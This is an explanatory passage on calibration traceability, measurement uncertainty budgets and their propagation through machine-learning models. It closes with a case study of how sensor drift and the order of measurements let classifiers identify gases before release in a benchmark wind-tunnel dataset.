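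A new organisation has run that arrangement since 1 January 2026, when it took over the work of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. Older documents will still refer to ILAC. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* reports that the arrangement covers accredited results from more than 70,000 laboratories.

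Another standard, ISO 10012, covers how an organisation manages its own measuring equipment and processes. It is useful inside a company but does not replace accreditation. In comments published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2022), ILAC asked for a reference to ISO 10012 to be removed from a joint guide because the standard no longer had any role in the ILAC arrangement.

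### What a calibration certificate contains

A sample certificate in the *6th International DCC-Conference Proceedings* (2026) of PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, shows how much calibration information there is to keep. The certificate is for an accelerometer, which turns vibration into electric charge. It lists the laboratory, customer, manufacturer, model and serial number, and gives the calibration date, 8 July 2022, separately from the issue date, 6 September 2022. A data set needs the calibration date, because the instrument could have changed in the two months before the certificate was issued.

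The results table lists the gain at different vibration frequencies. At 10 Hz the gain is 0.13017 ± 0.00026 picocoulombs per m/s². The certificate states a coverage factor of 2, so the ± figure is two standard uncertainties and gives about 95% coverage. At 10,000 Hz the gain is 0.14968, so a team that copied only the 10 Hz gain into its data set would overstate acceleration at 10,000 Hz by 15%.

The table also has a column for conformity, with "pass" in the 10 Hz row. The limits are 5% either side of the measured gain, which is 25 times the stated uncertainty of 0.2%. Recording only the pass would therefore lose nearly all the information the laboratory obtained.

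The same proceedings include a sample certificate for a balance, with its readings marked as taken before adjustment. Those readings describe the instrument that produced the existing data, while readings taken after an adjustment apply only to data collected later.

### How long a calibration lasts

A calibration certificate normally has no expiry date, and the instrument's owner decides when to calibrate again. The standard guidance is a joint guide by ILAC and OIML, available in Spanish as *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022). Each laboratory can choose one of the methods in the guide, or none of them, and is responsible for checking that its choice works.

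The simplest way to set the time between calibrations is the staircase method. The owner sets a maximum permissible error, say 0.5 °C, and a lower threshold, say 0.4 °C. A thermometer found 0.2 °C off after a year might go eighteen months before its next calibration, while one found 0.45 °C off might go only eight. With a control chart, the owner uses more of the calibration history, plotting successive results to predict when the error will reach the limit. A thermometer that starts with no error and drifts by 0.1 °C a year would reach 0.5 °C in five years. Owners can also count hours of use instead of months, make quick checks between full calibrations, or apply other statistical methods.

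All of these keep errors within the owner's tolerance, which may be too wide for the model. A weather service that accepts errors of 0.5 °C can reasonably go five years without recalibrating that thermometer. A model trained to detect slow warming then receives data containing the full 0.5 °C of drift, even though the thermometer was never out of specification.

The calibration interval also determines how much data one bad result puts in doubt. If a calibration finds the thermometer reading 0.7 °C high, nobody knows whether the error built up gradually or appeared a few days ago. Every hourly reading since the last good calibration is suspect, about 8,800 readings after one year and 44,000 after five. Intermediate checks reduce that number. A note to the joint guide, accepted by OIML, lists them with calibration schedules and process controls as a means of maintaining traceability.

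### What a training set has to record

Exporting the readings to a table of times, places and values can remove much of this information. Five fields preserve the chain from each value back to a standard.

| Field | What a user cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Instrument serial number | Match a reading to its certificate, or test whether a model has learned to recognise the instrument |
| Calibration date and certificate number | Look up the gain, offset and uncertainty, and limit the period in doubt |
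| Reference used | Find which sensors share an error |
| Firmware and processing version | Separate a step caused by software from a change in the world |
| Correction applied | Undo the correction, or avoid applying it twice |

The last field matters because someone can correct the same reading twice by mistake. The aged thermometer with a gain of 1.02 and an offset of 0.3 °C reads 20.7 °C in a room at 20 °C, and subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 1.02 recovers the 20.0. If a second person finds the same certificate and corrects the 20.0 again, they get 19.3 °C. Storing the raw reading next to the corrected one prevents this.

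The record may need more entries for some instruments. ILAC and OIML define measuring equipment to include software, reference data, reagents and consumables if they can influence the result. The record for a collection of stained tissue slides therefore includes the stain's batch number.

Calibration details take up little storage because they can go in a separate table, with the date from which each entry applies. A network of 1,000 sensors, each calibrated once a year, produces 10,000 entries in a decade, compared with about 88 million hourly readings. Recovering the details later from retired technicians and certificates in a filing cabinet takes far more work and is sometimes impossible.

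The datasheets that machine-learning teams publish with their data sets typically explain who collected the data and why, what each row represents, how the team cleaned the data, and what the licence allows. They may also include questions about what hardware collected the data and how the team validated that hardware, but "calibrated temperature sensors, checked annually" would be an acceptable answer. That answer describes the whole data set, so a reader can't use it to explain why one station's record drops by 0.5 °C in a single afternoon.

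Data engineers also use the word traceability for lineage, the record of which script produced which file. JCGM recommends the full term, metrological traceability, wherever a reader might confuse the two. A file can have a perfect lineage, with every processing step logged and reproducible, even if its temperatures are all 0.7 °C too high.

Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) at the UK's National Physical Laboratory extend traceability to AI models in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*. They treat a trained network as a measurement model, the function that turns input quantities into a result, and argue that its inputs should trace back to a measuring device. This can be manageable even for a model with hundreds of inputs, because JCGM asks only for effort in proportion to what each input contributes. If two inputs each have a standard uncertainty of 0.3 and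 the model's weights on them are 0.8 and 0.05, they contribute 0.24 and 0.015 to the uncertainty of the output. An auditor with limited time should start with the first input's calibration certificate. The labels deserve the same attention, since the model reproduces their errors.

### Certificates that software can read

Typing these fields in from a PDF is slow and error-prone. PTB has led the development of a replacement, the digital calibration certificate. PTB's *Digital Calibration Certificate (DCC)* describes it as an XML schema, a fixed structure for a text file that software can parse. Administrative data and results have separate places in the file, so a data pipeline can read the serial number and load the whole calibration curve without anyone retyping them. Cryptographic signatures show whether anyone has altered the file, according to PTB's *about us* page.

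Industry is starting to require the format. PTB's *DCC-Launch 2027* reports that from 1 January 2027 the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim will accept only digital certificates from its 60 external laboratories. These laboratories carry out 150,000 calibrations a year. PTB lists templates for resistance thermometers, humidity instruments and gauge blocks as ready to use. Templates for thermocouples, pH meters and pressure instruments were due in autumn 2026.

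The format is still changing, and at the February 2026 conference version 3.4.0 was a release candidate, for testing only. Programs also can't always interpret a valid file. A viewer presented at the conference can display any certificate that follows a recent version of the schema, but it draws interactive plots only if the laboratory arranged its tables in the recommended way. The German Calibration Service, DKD, is building a machine-readable list of standard terms to reduce the problem. Somebody still has to transcribe the paper certificates in older archives.

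### Where the chain stops

A calibration certificate describes an instrument on the day it was calibrated, under the conditions in the laboratory. PTB gives the example of steel, which expands by about 11 micrometres per metre for each degree Celsius. A 100 mm steel gauge block calibrated at 20 °C is therefore about 5.5 micrometres longer in a workshop at 25 °C, so its certified length is wrong there even though the calibration was done correctly.

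Some instruments can carry their own reference. High temperatures degrade thermocouples, and Adel and colleagues describe a design with a small metal ingot inside. While the ingot melts, the indicated temperature levels off, and the difference between that plateau and the metal's known melting point shows how far the sensor has drifted. Technicians used to identify the start of melting by eye, but the laboratory has built a machine-learning method that does it with a stated uncertainty. Like a single calibration bath, the ingot checks the sensor at only one temperature.

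JCGM also notes that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate or that no mistakes were made. For example, a thermometer with complete calibration records gives traceable readings even if it is mounted above a hot roof, where the air is warmer than the air it is meant to measure.

Many quantities that models use have no chain to an SI unit. A value can also be traced to a reference other than a unit definition. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) also lists the certified value of a reference material, and JCGM allows a measurement procedure. In Earth observation, a definition collected by the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS) accepts any stated reference, "not necessarily SI".

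Vegetation indices show why this freedom is necessary. The most common one is near-infrared reflectance minus red reflectance, divided by their sum. A satellite that measures reflectances of 0.45 and 0.05 gives an index of 0.80. If another satellite, whose red band covers slightly different wavelengths, measures 0.06 in the red, the index for the same field is 0.76. Both sets of reflectances can be correct, and even the planned satellites that carry an SI reference into orbit would not determine which bands define the index. The measurement procedure is part of the quantity's definition, so a data set has to specify the bands as carefully as the instrument.

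Cell images are harder still to trace to a standard, because the darkness of a stain has no unit and the label on a cell is a category instead of an amount. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, which went out for a vote in April 2026, adds a chapter on such categories, and the contents list in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DGuide 99* includes entries for examination standards, examination uncertainty and examination traceability. For a pathology data set, examination traceability would mean documenting how each label goes back to an agreed set of reference cases. Comparing the colours of the images would still require a shared physical reference, such as one slide that every laboratory stains and scans in the same way.

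## Stating an uncertainty and carrying it through a model

The traceability chain gives the uncertainty of a thermometer's calibration. A modeller also needs the uncertainty of the temperature the thermometer reports and of anything a model computes from it. Metrologists work these out with the rules in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), usually called the GUM. The GUM is a set of documents whose core method is in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected edition of a 1995 text.

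An error is the difference between a result and the true value, and nobody knows its exact size. The uncertainty describes how large the error could reasonably be, given what is known about the measurement.

### The measurement model and its budget

The method starts with an equation, the measurement model, that computes the measurand from everything that affects it. For the aged thermometer, with its gain of 1.02 and offset of 0.3 °C, in a shelter that warms up in the sun, the equation could be

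air temperature = (reading − offset) / gain − drift since calibration − heating of the shelter

The drift belongs in the equation even though its best estimate may well be zero, because its uncertainty isn't zero and would otherwise be left out of the stated uncertainty.

Each input needs a best estimate and a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation gets the uncertainty from the statistics of repeated readings. If ten readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, their mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.2 / √10 = 0.063 °C. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. A certificate that gives ±0.06 °C with a coverage factor of 2 implies a standard uncertainty of 0.03 °C. If the operator knows only that the sensor has drifted by at most 0.2 °C either way, every value in that range is equally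 plausible, and the standard uncertainty is 0.2 / √3 = 0.115 °C.

A Type B evaluation based on a good calibration history can be more reliable than a Type A evaluation based on ten readings, because a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%. The two types don't correspond to random and systematic error. For example, an operator who measures the shelter's heating by repeated comparison with a fan-ventilated thermometer is making a Type A evaluation of a systematic effect.

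The GUM combines the inputs with the law of propagation of uncertainty:

u²(result) = sum of (cᵢ × uᵢ)² + 2 × sum over pairs of cᵢ × cⱼ × covariance(i, j)

Here uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i, and cᵢ is its sensitivity, the change in the result per unit change in that input. The covariance measures how far the errors of two inputs move together. Some accounts leave out the covariance. *Measurement Uncertainty* (Schmitt, 2024), which applies the GUM to factory inspection, gives only the squared terms and restricts their use to independent inputs.

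The thermometer's gain and offset are correlated because both depend on the reading in the 0 °C bath. Noise that raises the offset lowers the gain. Suppose noise gives each bath comparison a standard uncertainty of 0.05 °C. At 20 °C, the offset then contributes an uncertainty of 0.049 °C and the gain contributes 0.046 °C. Their covariance is negative, so the combined uncertainty is 0.037 °C, compared with 0.067 °C if they were independent.

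The full uncertainty budget for one result, with invented figures, is

| Source | Evidence | Type | Contribution (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the mean of ten readings | Standard deviation of 0.2 °C | A | 0.062 |
| Gain and offset, with their covariance | Repeated bath comparisons | A | 0.037 |
| Reference thermometer in the baths | Certificate, ±0.06 °C, coverage factor 2 | B | 0.030 |
| Drift since calibration | Within ±0.2 °C | B | 0.115 |
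| Heating of the shelter | Between 0 and 0.4 °C | B | 0.115 |
| Combined | | | 0.18 |

A mean reading of 20.7 °C becomes 20.0 °C after the gain and offset correction and 19.8 °C after subtracting 0.2 °C, the midpoint of the range for the heating. The result is 19.8 ± 0.36 °C with a coverage factor of 2. The operator can also use the budget to decide what to improve. Taking 100 readings instead of ten would lower the combined uncertainty only to 0.17 °C, while an extra check that halves the drift limit would lower it to 0.15 °C.

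### A thousand readings, one calibration

A training set contains many results from the same instrument, and these results share part of their error. Suppose 1,000 readings each have a random error with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, and all share one calibration error with a standard uncertainty of 0.2. Averaging the readings reduces the random part to 0.016 but leaves the shared part at 0.2, so the mean has an uncertainty of 0.20. An analyst who treated every error as independent would give each reading an uncertainty of √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 and the mean an uncertainty of 0.54 / √1000 = 0.017, about a twelfth of the correct value.

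The correlation between any two of these readings is only 0.14, but there are about 500,000 pairs, and together their covariance terms add more to the variance of the average than the readings' individual variances do. The 1,000 readings carry as much information about the average as seven independent readings would, and a million readings from the same instrument would carry no more than that.

If the shared calibration error stays constant, it cancels when one monthly mean is subtracted from another, and the difference between two means of 1,000 readings each is uncertain by only 0.022. An archive that is poor for learning absolute temperature can therefore still be excellent for learning how temperature changes from month to month.

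For a large training set, adding instruments therefore helps more than adding rows from the same ones. With 50 stations, 20,000 readings from each, and independent calibration errors of 0.2, the overall mean is uncertain by 0.2 / √50 = 0.028. Collecting ten times as many readings from the same stations doesn't change that, but doubling the number of stations lowers it to 0.020. Treating the million rows as independent would give 0.0005. JCGM warns that leaving out such dependencies without justification can make results incompatible with one another or break a traceability chain.

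The covariance matrix of a million rows has a trillion entries, but nobody has to store it. In a supplement to the GUM, JCGM (2008) suggests rewriting dependent inputs in terms of the independent quantities behind them. For a data set, this means recording the uncertainty of the random error and a calibration identifier in each row, and the uncertainty of each calibration error in a separate table. A single uncertainty column with 0.54 in every row would be correct for each reading, but it would not be enough to work out the uncertainty of an average.

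### Simulation in place of the formula

The propagation formula replaces the measurement model with a straight line around the best estimates. It is exact for linear models and a good approximation for models that are nearly straight over the range of the uncertainty. For other models, the supplement describes a Monte Carlo method. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each input, draws one value from each distribution, computes the result, and repeats the draw and calculation many times. The average of the results is the estimate, their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty, and the range that holds the middle 95% is a coverage interval.

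The distribution assigned to an input depends on what the analyst knows about it. If only the limits are known, the distribution is flat between them. If an estimate and a standard uncertainty are known, it is normal. If a thermostat makes a room's temperature cycle smoothly between two limits, the temperature spends most of its time near the limits, so the distribution is U-shaped. With limits of ±0.2 °C, its standard deviation is 0.14 °C, compared with 0.115 °C for a flat distribution with the same limits.

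Simulation handles shared errors without a covariance formula. In each repetition, the program draws one calibration error for all 1,000 readings and a separate random error for each, adds them to the readings, and takes the mean. The means have a standard deviation of about 0.20. If the program instead draws a new calibration error for each reading, the standard deviation is 0.017, because this repeats the mistake of treating the calibration errors as independent.

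JCGM treats the Monte Carlo result as the reference for checking the propagation formula. Many laboratories probably never make the comparison. In *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty*, Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues (2024) counted 24 European courses open to staff of calibration and testing laboratories. Of these, 23 covered the propagation formula, eight covered the Monte Carlo method, and two covered the use of both for models with several outputs.

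### Passing uncertainty through a trained network

When a trained network replaces the measurement model, the sensitivities are the network's gradients. Computing them with standard software takes about as much work as one extra pass through the network.

The covariances matter as much here as in the budget, because the uncertainty of each input is not enough to tell which of two models is more reliable. Suppose the two wavelength channels in the earlier example, with weights of 5 and −5, are each uncertain by 0.1. A shared error cancels, but independent errors make the output uncertain by 0.71. For a model that averages the same channels, the uncertainty is 0.07 with independent errors and 0.10 with a shared one.

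The formula can also fail badly for parts of a network. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If such a unit receives −0.1 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, its slope at that point is zero, so the formula gives an output of 0 with no uncertainty. Simulation gives an average output of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.26. In a whole network, the kinks of many units partly smooth out, by varying amounts. Running a few hundred perturbed copies of an input through the network takes little compute and shows whether the formula is accurate there.

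It is easy to count the same uncertainty twice. The one-input model with a slope of 0.8, trained on readings with a random error of 0.5, makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.45 on held-out data. That figure already includes the effect of the random error in the readings. Someone who also passes the 0.5 through the slope, getting 0.40, and combines it with the 0.45 would state an uncertainty of 0.60, which is too large. Only input errors that the held-out data don't reflect should be included separately, such as the calibration error of a newly installed sensor. If that error has a standard uncertainty of 0.2, it contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the combined uncertainty is 0.47.

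The methods above treat the network as fixed. Adel and colleagues point out that conventional GUM practice assumes a known measurement model, while a machine-learning model is learned from data and is itself uncertain. Carrying input uncertainty through a fixed network therefore leaves out the uncertainty in its weights. They also criticize many machine-learning methods for modeling random error in the outputs but not in the inputs.

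Training several networks from different random starting points gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the weights. Suppose five networks' answers for one input have a standard deviation of 0.27, and the input's own uncertainty gives each answer a standard deviation of 0.30. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is 0.40. Uncertainty about the form of the model is harder to capture, because five straight lines fitted to a curved relation will agree closely and all be wrong in the same places. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, list the choice of model as a separate source of uncertainty and note that evaluations usually ignore it.

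Bilson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Adel's paper, are more optimistic about the existing rules. They think the GUM can in principle handle any machine-learning regression, because a part published in 2020 covers models fitted to data, including the uncertainty of the fitted parameters. They are right in principle, but a network with a million weights has a parameter covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so its users need approximations that the GUM doesn't yet provide. JCGM has planned a part on Bayesian methods, which might help.

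### Training on stated uncertainties

Stated uncertainties can also improve training. The simplest method is a weighted loss, which multiplies each sample's squared error by 1/u², where u is the standard uncertainty of its label. A label with u = 0.3 then counts four times as much as one with u = 0.6.

Weighting each label by its own uncertainty works well for independent errors but can fail badly for shared ones. Suppose instrument A supplies 1,000 labels with a random error of 0.5 and a shared error of 0.2, while instrument B supplies ten labels with the same random error but a shared error of only 0.05. Weighting row by row gives A 99% of the influence on the average, which then has an uncertainty of 0.20. Weighting each instrument by the uncertainty of its own mean gives A 41% and B 59%, and reduces the uncertainty to 0.13. A neural network can be trained in an equivalent way by fitting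 one unknown offset per instrument and adding a penalty of (offset / stated shared error)² for each, which lets the fit shift A's labels more easily than B's.

Errors in the inputs require a different change. *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (Martin and Elster, 2021) adapts the classical errors-in-variables model from statistics to neural networks. The network's function acts on the true input, which nobody observes, and the recorded input is the true one plus noise. Training has to allow for all the true inputs that could have produced each recorded value. Ordinary regression attributes all the leftover scatter to the output, and Martin and Elster note that deep-learning researchers often regard this scatter as irreducible ambiguity in the labels. That would be wrong for the one-input model, where the labels are exact and the scatter of 0.45 left by an ordinary fit comes entirely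 from the readings.

Errors-in-variables training requires an estimate of the input uncertainty. If the true inputs and the errors in the one-input example are all normally distributed, the data fit every slope from 0.8 to 1 equally well. A slope of 0.8 corresponds to perfect readings and noisy labels, and a slope of 1 to exact labels and an input error of 0.5. More data can't narrow this range, but an uncertainty budget with an input error of 0.5 fixes the slope at 1. That slope relates the true values, so to predict from a noisy reading, the model still has to average over the true inputs that could have produced it.

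The method also takes a lot of computation. Bilson and colleagues judged it impractical for a network that detects an irregular heartbeat from more than 100,000 pulse recordings. They instead used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each prediction and measures how much the answer changes. They acknowledge that this does not explicitly model uncertainty in the inputs.

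### When the output is a class

The GUM's method is for quantities, but a class such as "cloud" or "forest" has no magnitude and therefore no standard deviation. Bilson and colleagues propose stating a probability for every class and passing all of these probabilities on to later calculations.

Bilson and colleagues give the example of the mask that removes clouds from images taken by Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission. Such masks have traditionally applied thresholds to measured reflectance. Suppose a pixel counts as cloud if its reflectance is above 0.20, and one pixel reads 0.22 with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The probability that its true reflectance is above the threshold is 84%. The GUM's document on pass-or-fail testing covers this calculation for a fixed limit, such as a legal maximum for mercury in water. Bilson and colleagues point out that a cloud threshold is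 uncertain too, because experts choose it from experience. If the threshold's standard uncertainty is also 0.02, the probability drops to 76%.

A calibration error moves many pixels across the threshold in the same direction. If the sensor reads 5% high, the mask removes every clear pixel with a true reflectance between about 0.19 and 0.20, in every image. A model trained on the remaining pixels then has no examples of surfaces in that range.

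Keeping the full list of class probabilities matters when another model uses the class. Suppose a pixel has a 90% probability of being cropland and a 10% probability of being forest, and a later model estimates a quantity as 10 ± 1 for cropland and 20 ± 2 for forest. Using only the likelier class gives 10 ± 1. Using both gives an average of 11 with a standard deviation of 3.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the class. The probability of the top class alone would not be enough for this calculation. Bilson and colleagues compare two predictions over six classes that both give the top class 0.5. The first gives each of the other five classes 0.1, while the second gives one of them 0.46.

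They also tested a classifier that accounts for measurement uncertainty. It used Sentinel-2 reflectances in ten bands to sort 189,142 pixels from a 20 by 20 kilometre area of Scotland into four types of land cover. To represent uncertainty about atmospheric haze, which they say is usually the largest source, they computed 25 versions of each pixel's reflectance. After training on a tenth of the pixels from June 2020, the classifier got 1.2% of the remaining 2020 pixels wrong and 5.7% of the pixels from June 2021. Its stated probabilities became less certain in 2021, as they should, but a normalised score that penalises confident mistakes rose about sevenfold while the error rate rose less than fivefold, so the probabilities did not become uncertain enough to match the increase in errors.

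The test has two weaknesses. Its labels came from existing land-cover maps, restricted to pixels where an earlier classifier's confidence was above 95%, so the error rates measure agreement with those maps on easy pixels. The test also does not separate a change in the sensor from a change in the season or the atmosphere between the two dates.

### What ensembles and conformal intervals leave out

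Machine-learning teams often estimate uncertainty from the model and the data, without an uncertainty budget. Schmitt defends this practice for factory inspection. He writes that propagating uncertainty through models with up to millions of parameters is unfeasible in practice, and that engineers can't reliably state distributions for shop-floor sensors that may never have been calibrated. In his view, probabilistic models make a separate calculation unnecessary because they supply an uncertainty with each prediction. He has a point about uncalibrated sensors, but the model can learn only the errors that vary within its training data.

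Conformal prediction is a popular method for putting intervals around a model's predictions. The team holds back some rows, measures the model's errors on them, and finds the size that 90% of the errors don't exceed. That size becomes the half-width of the interval around every new prediction. If the new rows resemble the held-back ones, the intervals are mathematically guaranteed to contain the recorded value about 90% of the time. Like good confidence calibration, the guarantee doesn't cover an error that all the labels share, because it applies only to the recorded value.

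Suppose the model's errors against the recorded labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the labels share a calibration error with a standard uncertainty of 0.2. A 90% interval based only on the errors against the labels has a half-width of 0.49. Averaged over the possible calibration errors, it contains the true value about 83% of the time, a shortfall few users would notice. Coverage falls much further for averages. If the prediction errors are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the mean of 1,000 predictions is ±0.016, which contains the true mean only about 6% of the time. Maps of regional averages and climate trends pieced together from several instruments are vulnerable to this problem.

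The spread of an ensemble also leaves out calibration error. The members differ in their starting weights, and sometimes in which rows they train on, but they all learn from labels with the same calibration error. Adding data shrinks the spread without reducing that error.

Both methods can capture calibration error if the data allow it. When many instruments supply the labels, the team can hold out whole instruments instead of random rows, so that the held-out errors include the differences between instruments. With 50 instruments, however, the guarantee is based on only 50 examples, no matter how many rows there are, and it still misses any error that all the instruments share. Alternatively, the team can measure the held-out errors against a much more accurate reference instrument, so that those errors include the calibration error.

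Without either, the calibration error has to come from the budget. For a single prediction, the team adds the variances, which gives a standard uncertainty of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36 instead of 0.3, and a 90% half-width of 0.59. For the mean of 1,000 predictions, the standard uncertainty is 0.20. If the calibration error affects the model in a more complicated way, an ensemble can include it with almost no extra computation. Before training each member, the team draws a calibration error for every instrument from the budget and adds it to that instrument's data, so the members differ in calibration as well as weights. Ten members give the spread to within about 24%. The draws should include only the shared errors, because extra random noise in the inputs would flatten the model's slope further.

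## Choosing the order of measurements so that drift cannot give away the answer

An uncertainty budget can cover a calibration error unrelated to the labels, but it can't help if a laboratory measures one gas in spring and another in autumn. The drift between the seasons then correlates with the labels, and a model can use it as a shortcut, much as the pneumonia model used the hospital. The laboratory can prevent this by taking its measurements in an order that keeps drift unrelated to the labels. The best-documented failure is a set of gas recordings that researchers used as a benchmark for eight years before anyone published a check of the measurement order.

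### The wind-tunnel recordings

Between December 2010 and April 2012, a team at the University of California San Diego released ten gases, including ammonia, methane and toluene, into a wind tunnel 2.5 metres long. Nine modules, each with eight metal-oxide sensors, stood in a line across the tunnel. The team tested each gas at six distances from the source, five heater voltages and three wind speeds, and repeated every combination 20 times, for a total of 18,000 recordings. Each recording covers 20 seconds of clean air, three minutes of gas and another minute of clean air. After each recording, the fan ran at full speed for two minutes to clear the tunnel.

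Drift would have done little harm if the gases had been presented in random order, and the published descriptions say they were. *Dataset from chemical gas sensor array in turbulent wind tunnel* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and colleagues, 2015) states that the team "randomly selected one of the ten described chemical volatiles" for each recording.

The file names contradict this. Each begins with a date and time, in a format explained on the download page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas sensor arrays in open sampling settings* (2013). A name starting with 201106060617 belongs to a recording made at 06:17 on 6 June 2011. In *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found from these times that the original team had measured the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart. Batches of different gases rarely overlapped,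 and the original team never alternated gases from one recording to the next. It also stepped through the distances, wind speeds and heater voltages in sequence. Jordi Fonollosa, the first author of the 2015 description, also co-wrote the study that corrected it.

### Naming a gas before its release

Dennler and colleagues then tested how well a program could identify the gas from clean air alone. They used recordings from one module at one distance, wind speed and heater voltage, which left about 20 recordings of each gas. They excluded one of the module's eight sensors because it was too noisy, and trained a linear classifier on a random 80% of the recordings. Using only the first 0.1 second of each recording, 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, the classifier identified the gas correctly in 94.3% of the remaining recordings. Guessing would have scored 10%. From 40 seconds on,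 accuracy was 100%, so a benchmark user would have seen a perfect score even though the classifier could reach 94.3% without any gas.

The usual remedy is to subtract each sensor's starting value. Accuracy at the first instant then falls to chance, because every recording starts at zero. But accuracy was clearly above chance at 5 seconds, 15 seconds before the gas was released, and it reached about 80% at 35 seconds. The 80% is weaker evidence than the result at 5 seconds, because some gas may already have reached the sensors. The gas had been flowing for 15 seconds, and air moving at 0.21 metres per second covers about 3 metres in that time, more than the length of the tunnel.

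Subtracting the baseline fails because it removes the starting level but not the change that follows. Dennler and colleagues suspect that the sensors were still recovering from earlier exposures. In a batch, the previous gas is nearly always the same as the next one, so a sensor still recovering from toluene is a good sign that the next gas is toluene. Baselines also varied most in the modules near the tunnel's centre line, where the gas is most concentrated, so the gases probably caused much of the drift.

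Dennler and colleagues also looked for the part of the data least affected by drift. They chose methanol, ethylene and butanol, which had been measured close together in time, dropped the sensor type that drifted most, and switched to a steadier module. On the raw signal, accuracy was about 75% before the gas was released and hardly changed afterwards. With the starting value subtracted, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33% until the release and then rose to slightly above 60%, as it should in a sound experiment. They consider this subset usable as a benchmark. The 60% could understate what the sensors can do, because the module stood to one side of the plume, or overstate it, because the three gases were still measured in batches and the sensors' sensitivity may have changed between them.

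### What the benchmark's users did next

In their preprint, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) counted 17 papers (18 in the published version) that had used the recordings to benchmark gas classification, and urged the teams behind them to re-evaluate their results. None of the papers described subtracting the baseline, and at least one reported an accuracy of 100%. Nobody knows how much each result was inflated, since the papers use different parts of the data and few of the teams released their code. Some of the papers are about general numerical methods and used the gas data only as an example, so inflated results matter less to their conclusions.

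At least one group seems to have gone back to the data. In *A Study of Drift Effect in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor*, Chang, Byun and colleagues (2023) used several deep-learning methods to confirm that the gas can be identified before its release. Two of them appear to have written one of the 18 papers.

Another case led to a public dispute. In 2020 Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland published a network, modelled on the brain's smell circuits, that learned each gas from a single sample and then recognised it despite heavy added noise. In *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, a 2024 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker reran the code. The network recognised toluene equally well from a sample taken at 15 seconds, before the gas was released. It failed when they trained it on one recording of a gas and tested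 it on another. After they subtracted the baseline, it failed even without added noise.

Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) replied that the comment describes the data correctly but that the problem is irrelevant to their findings, because they had tested only whether the network could restore a sample it had already learned. They attribute the failure on new recordings to the plume, which reaches each sensor at a different strength every time. They also found a fault in the comment's simpler rival program, which accepted all 100 random inputs as known gases. Their defence holds for restoring a corrupted pattern, but they give up the claim most readers would care about, that the network can recognise a gas, since a test that works as well on clean air as on toluene is not evidence of recognising toluene.

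*A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) still splits the wind-tunnel recordings at random and doesn't discuss their order. Its networks had to identify six gases and reject four that were absent from training. Both the proposed method and the simplest baseline identified the known gases with 100.00% accuracy, and the proposed method rejected 99.57% of the unknown ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the unknown gases came from different batches than the known ones, so a network could have rejected them because the sensors' state had changed. As of November 2025, the download page still presented the data as a ten-gas discrimination problem, without a warning.

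*Online gas classification at the edge* (Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca, 2026) cites Dennler's study and uses new data, recorded with ethylene, methane and carbon monoxide in random order. At the moment of each switch, the classifier scored 38.5%, where chance is 33.3%. With 300 test exposures, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the score was roughly two standard errors above chance. Accuracy rose quickly once the new gas arrived and averaged 88% over the exposures. That is lower than the wind-tunnel scores and much easier to believe, but 900 exposures of 20 seconds are only five hours of data, too little to show how the classifier would cope with months of drift.

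### The 36-month set

The wind-tunnel recordings are easy to confuse with the 36-month gas recordings that Landers used, which come from the same university. The 36-month set is smaller, with 16 sensors and six gases, and was built to study drift. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes a sealed 60-millilitre chamber into which the system injected the gases in random order, with 50 seconds of clean air before each and 200 seconds after.

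The mix of gases still varied over time. The set has no toluene measurements from month 11 to month 16, and ammonia makes up 16% of the first batch but 49% of the eighth. Based on the published counts, always guessing ammonia, the most common gas overall, would be right 21.6% of the time, and guessing the most common gas in each batch would be right 24.7% of the time. The date therefore helps little in identifying the gas in this set, whereas in the wind-tunnel set it is almost enough on its own.

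The 36-month set can't be checked as thoroughly because it contains features computed from each measurement instead of the raw signal, with the clean-air reading already subtracted. Users have to trust that the measurements were taken in "random order", a phrase that also appeared in the description of the wind-tunnel set.

A newer record of long-term drift, *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* by Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, does include the raw signals. It covers three substances measured over twelve months with a commercial electronic nose of 62 sensors.

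### Choosing an order

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 recordings each of gases A and B, and the sensor's offset rises steadily by 1.0 over the 200 recordings. The order of the recordings determines how much of this drift looks like a difference between the gases, and how well a model could guess each gas from traces of the one before it.

| Order | Offset difference between A and B | Best guess from the previous gas |
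|---|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 0.5 | over 99% |
| A, B, A, B and so on | 0.005 | 100% |
| All 200 shuffled | about 0.04, in either direction | 50% |
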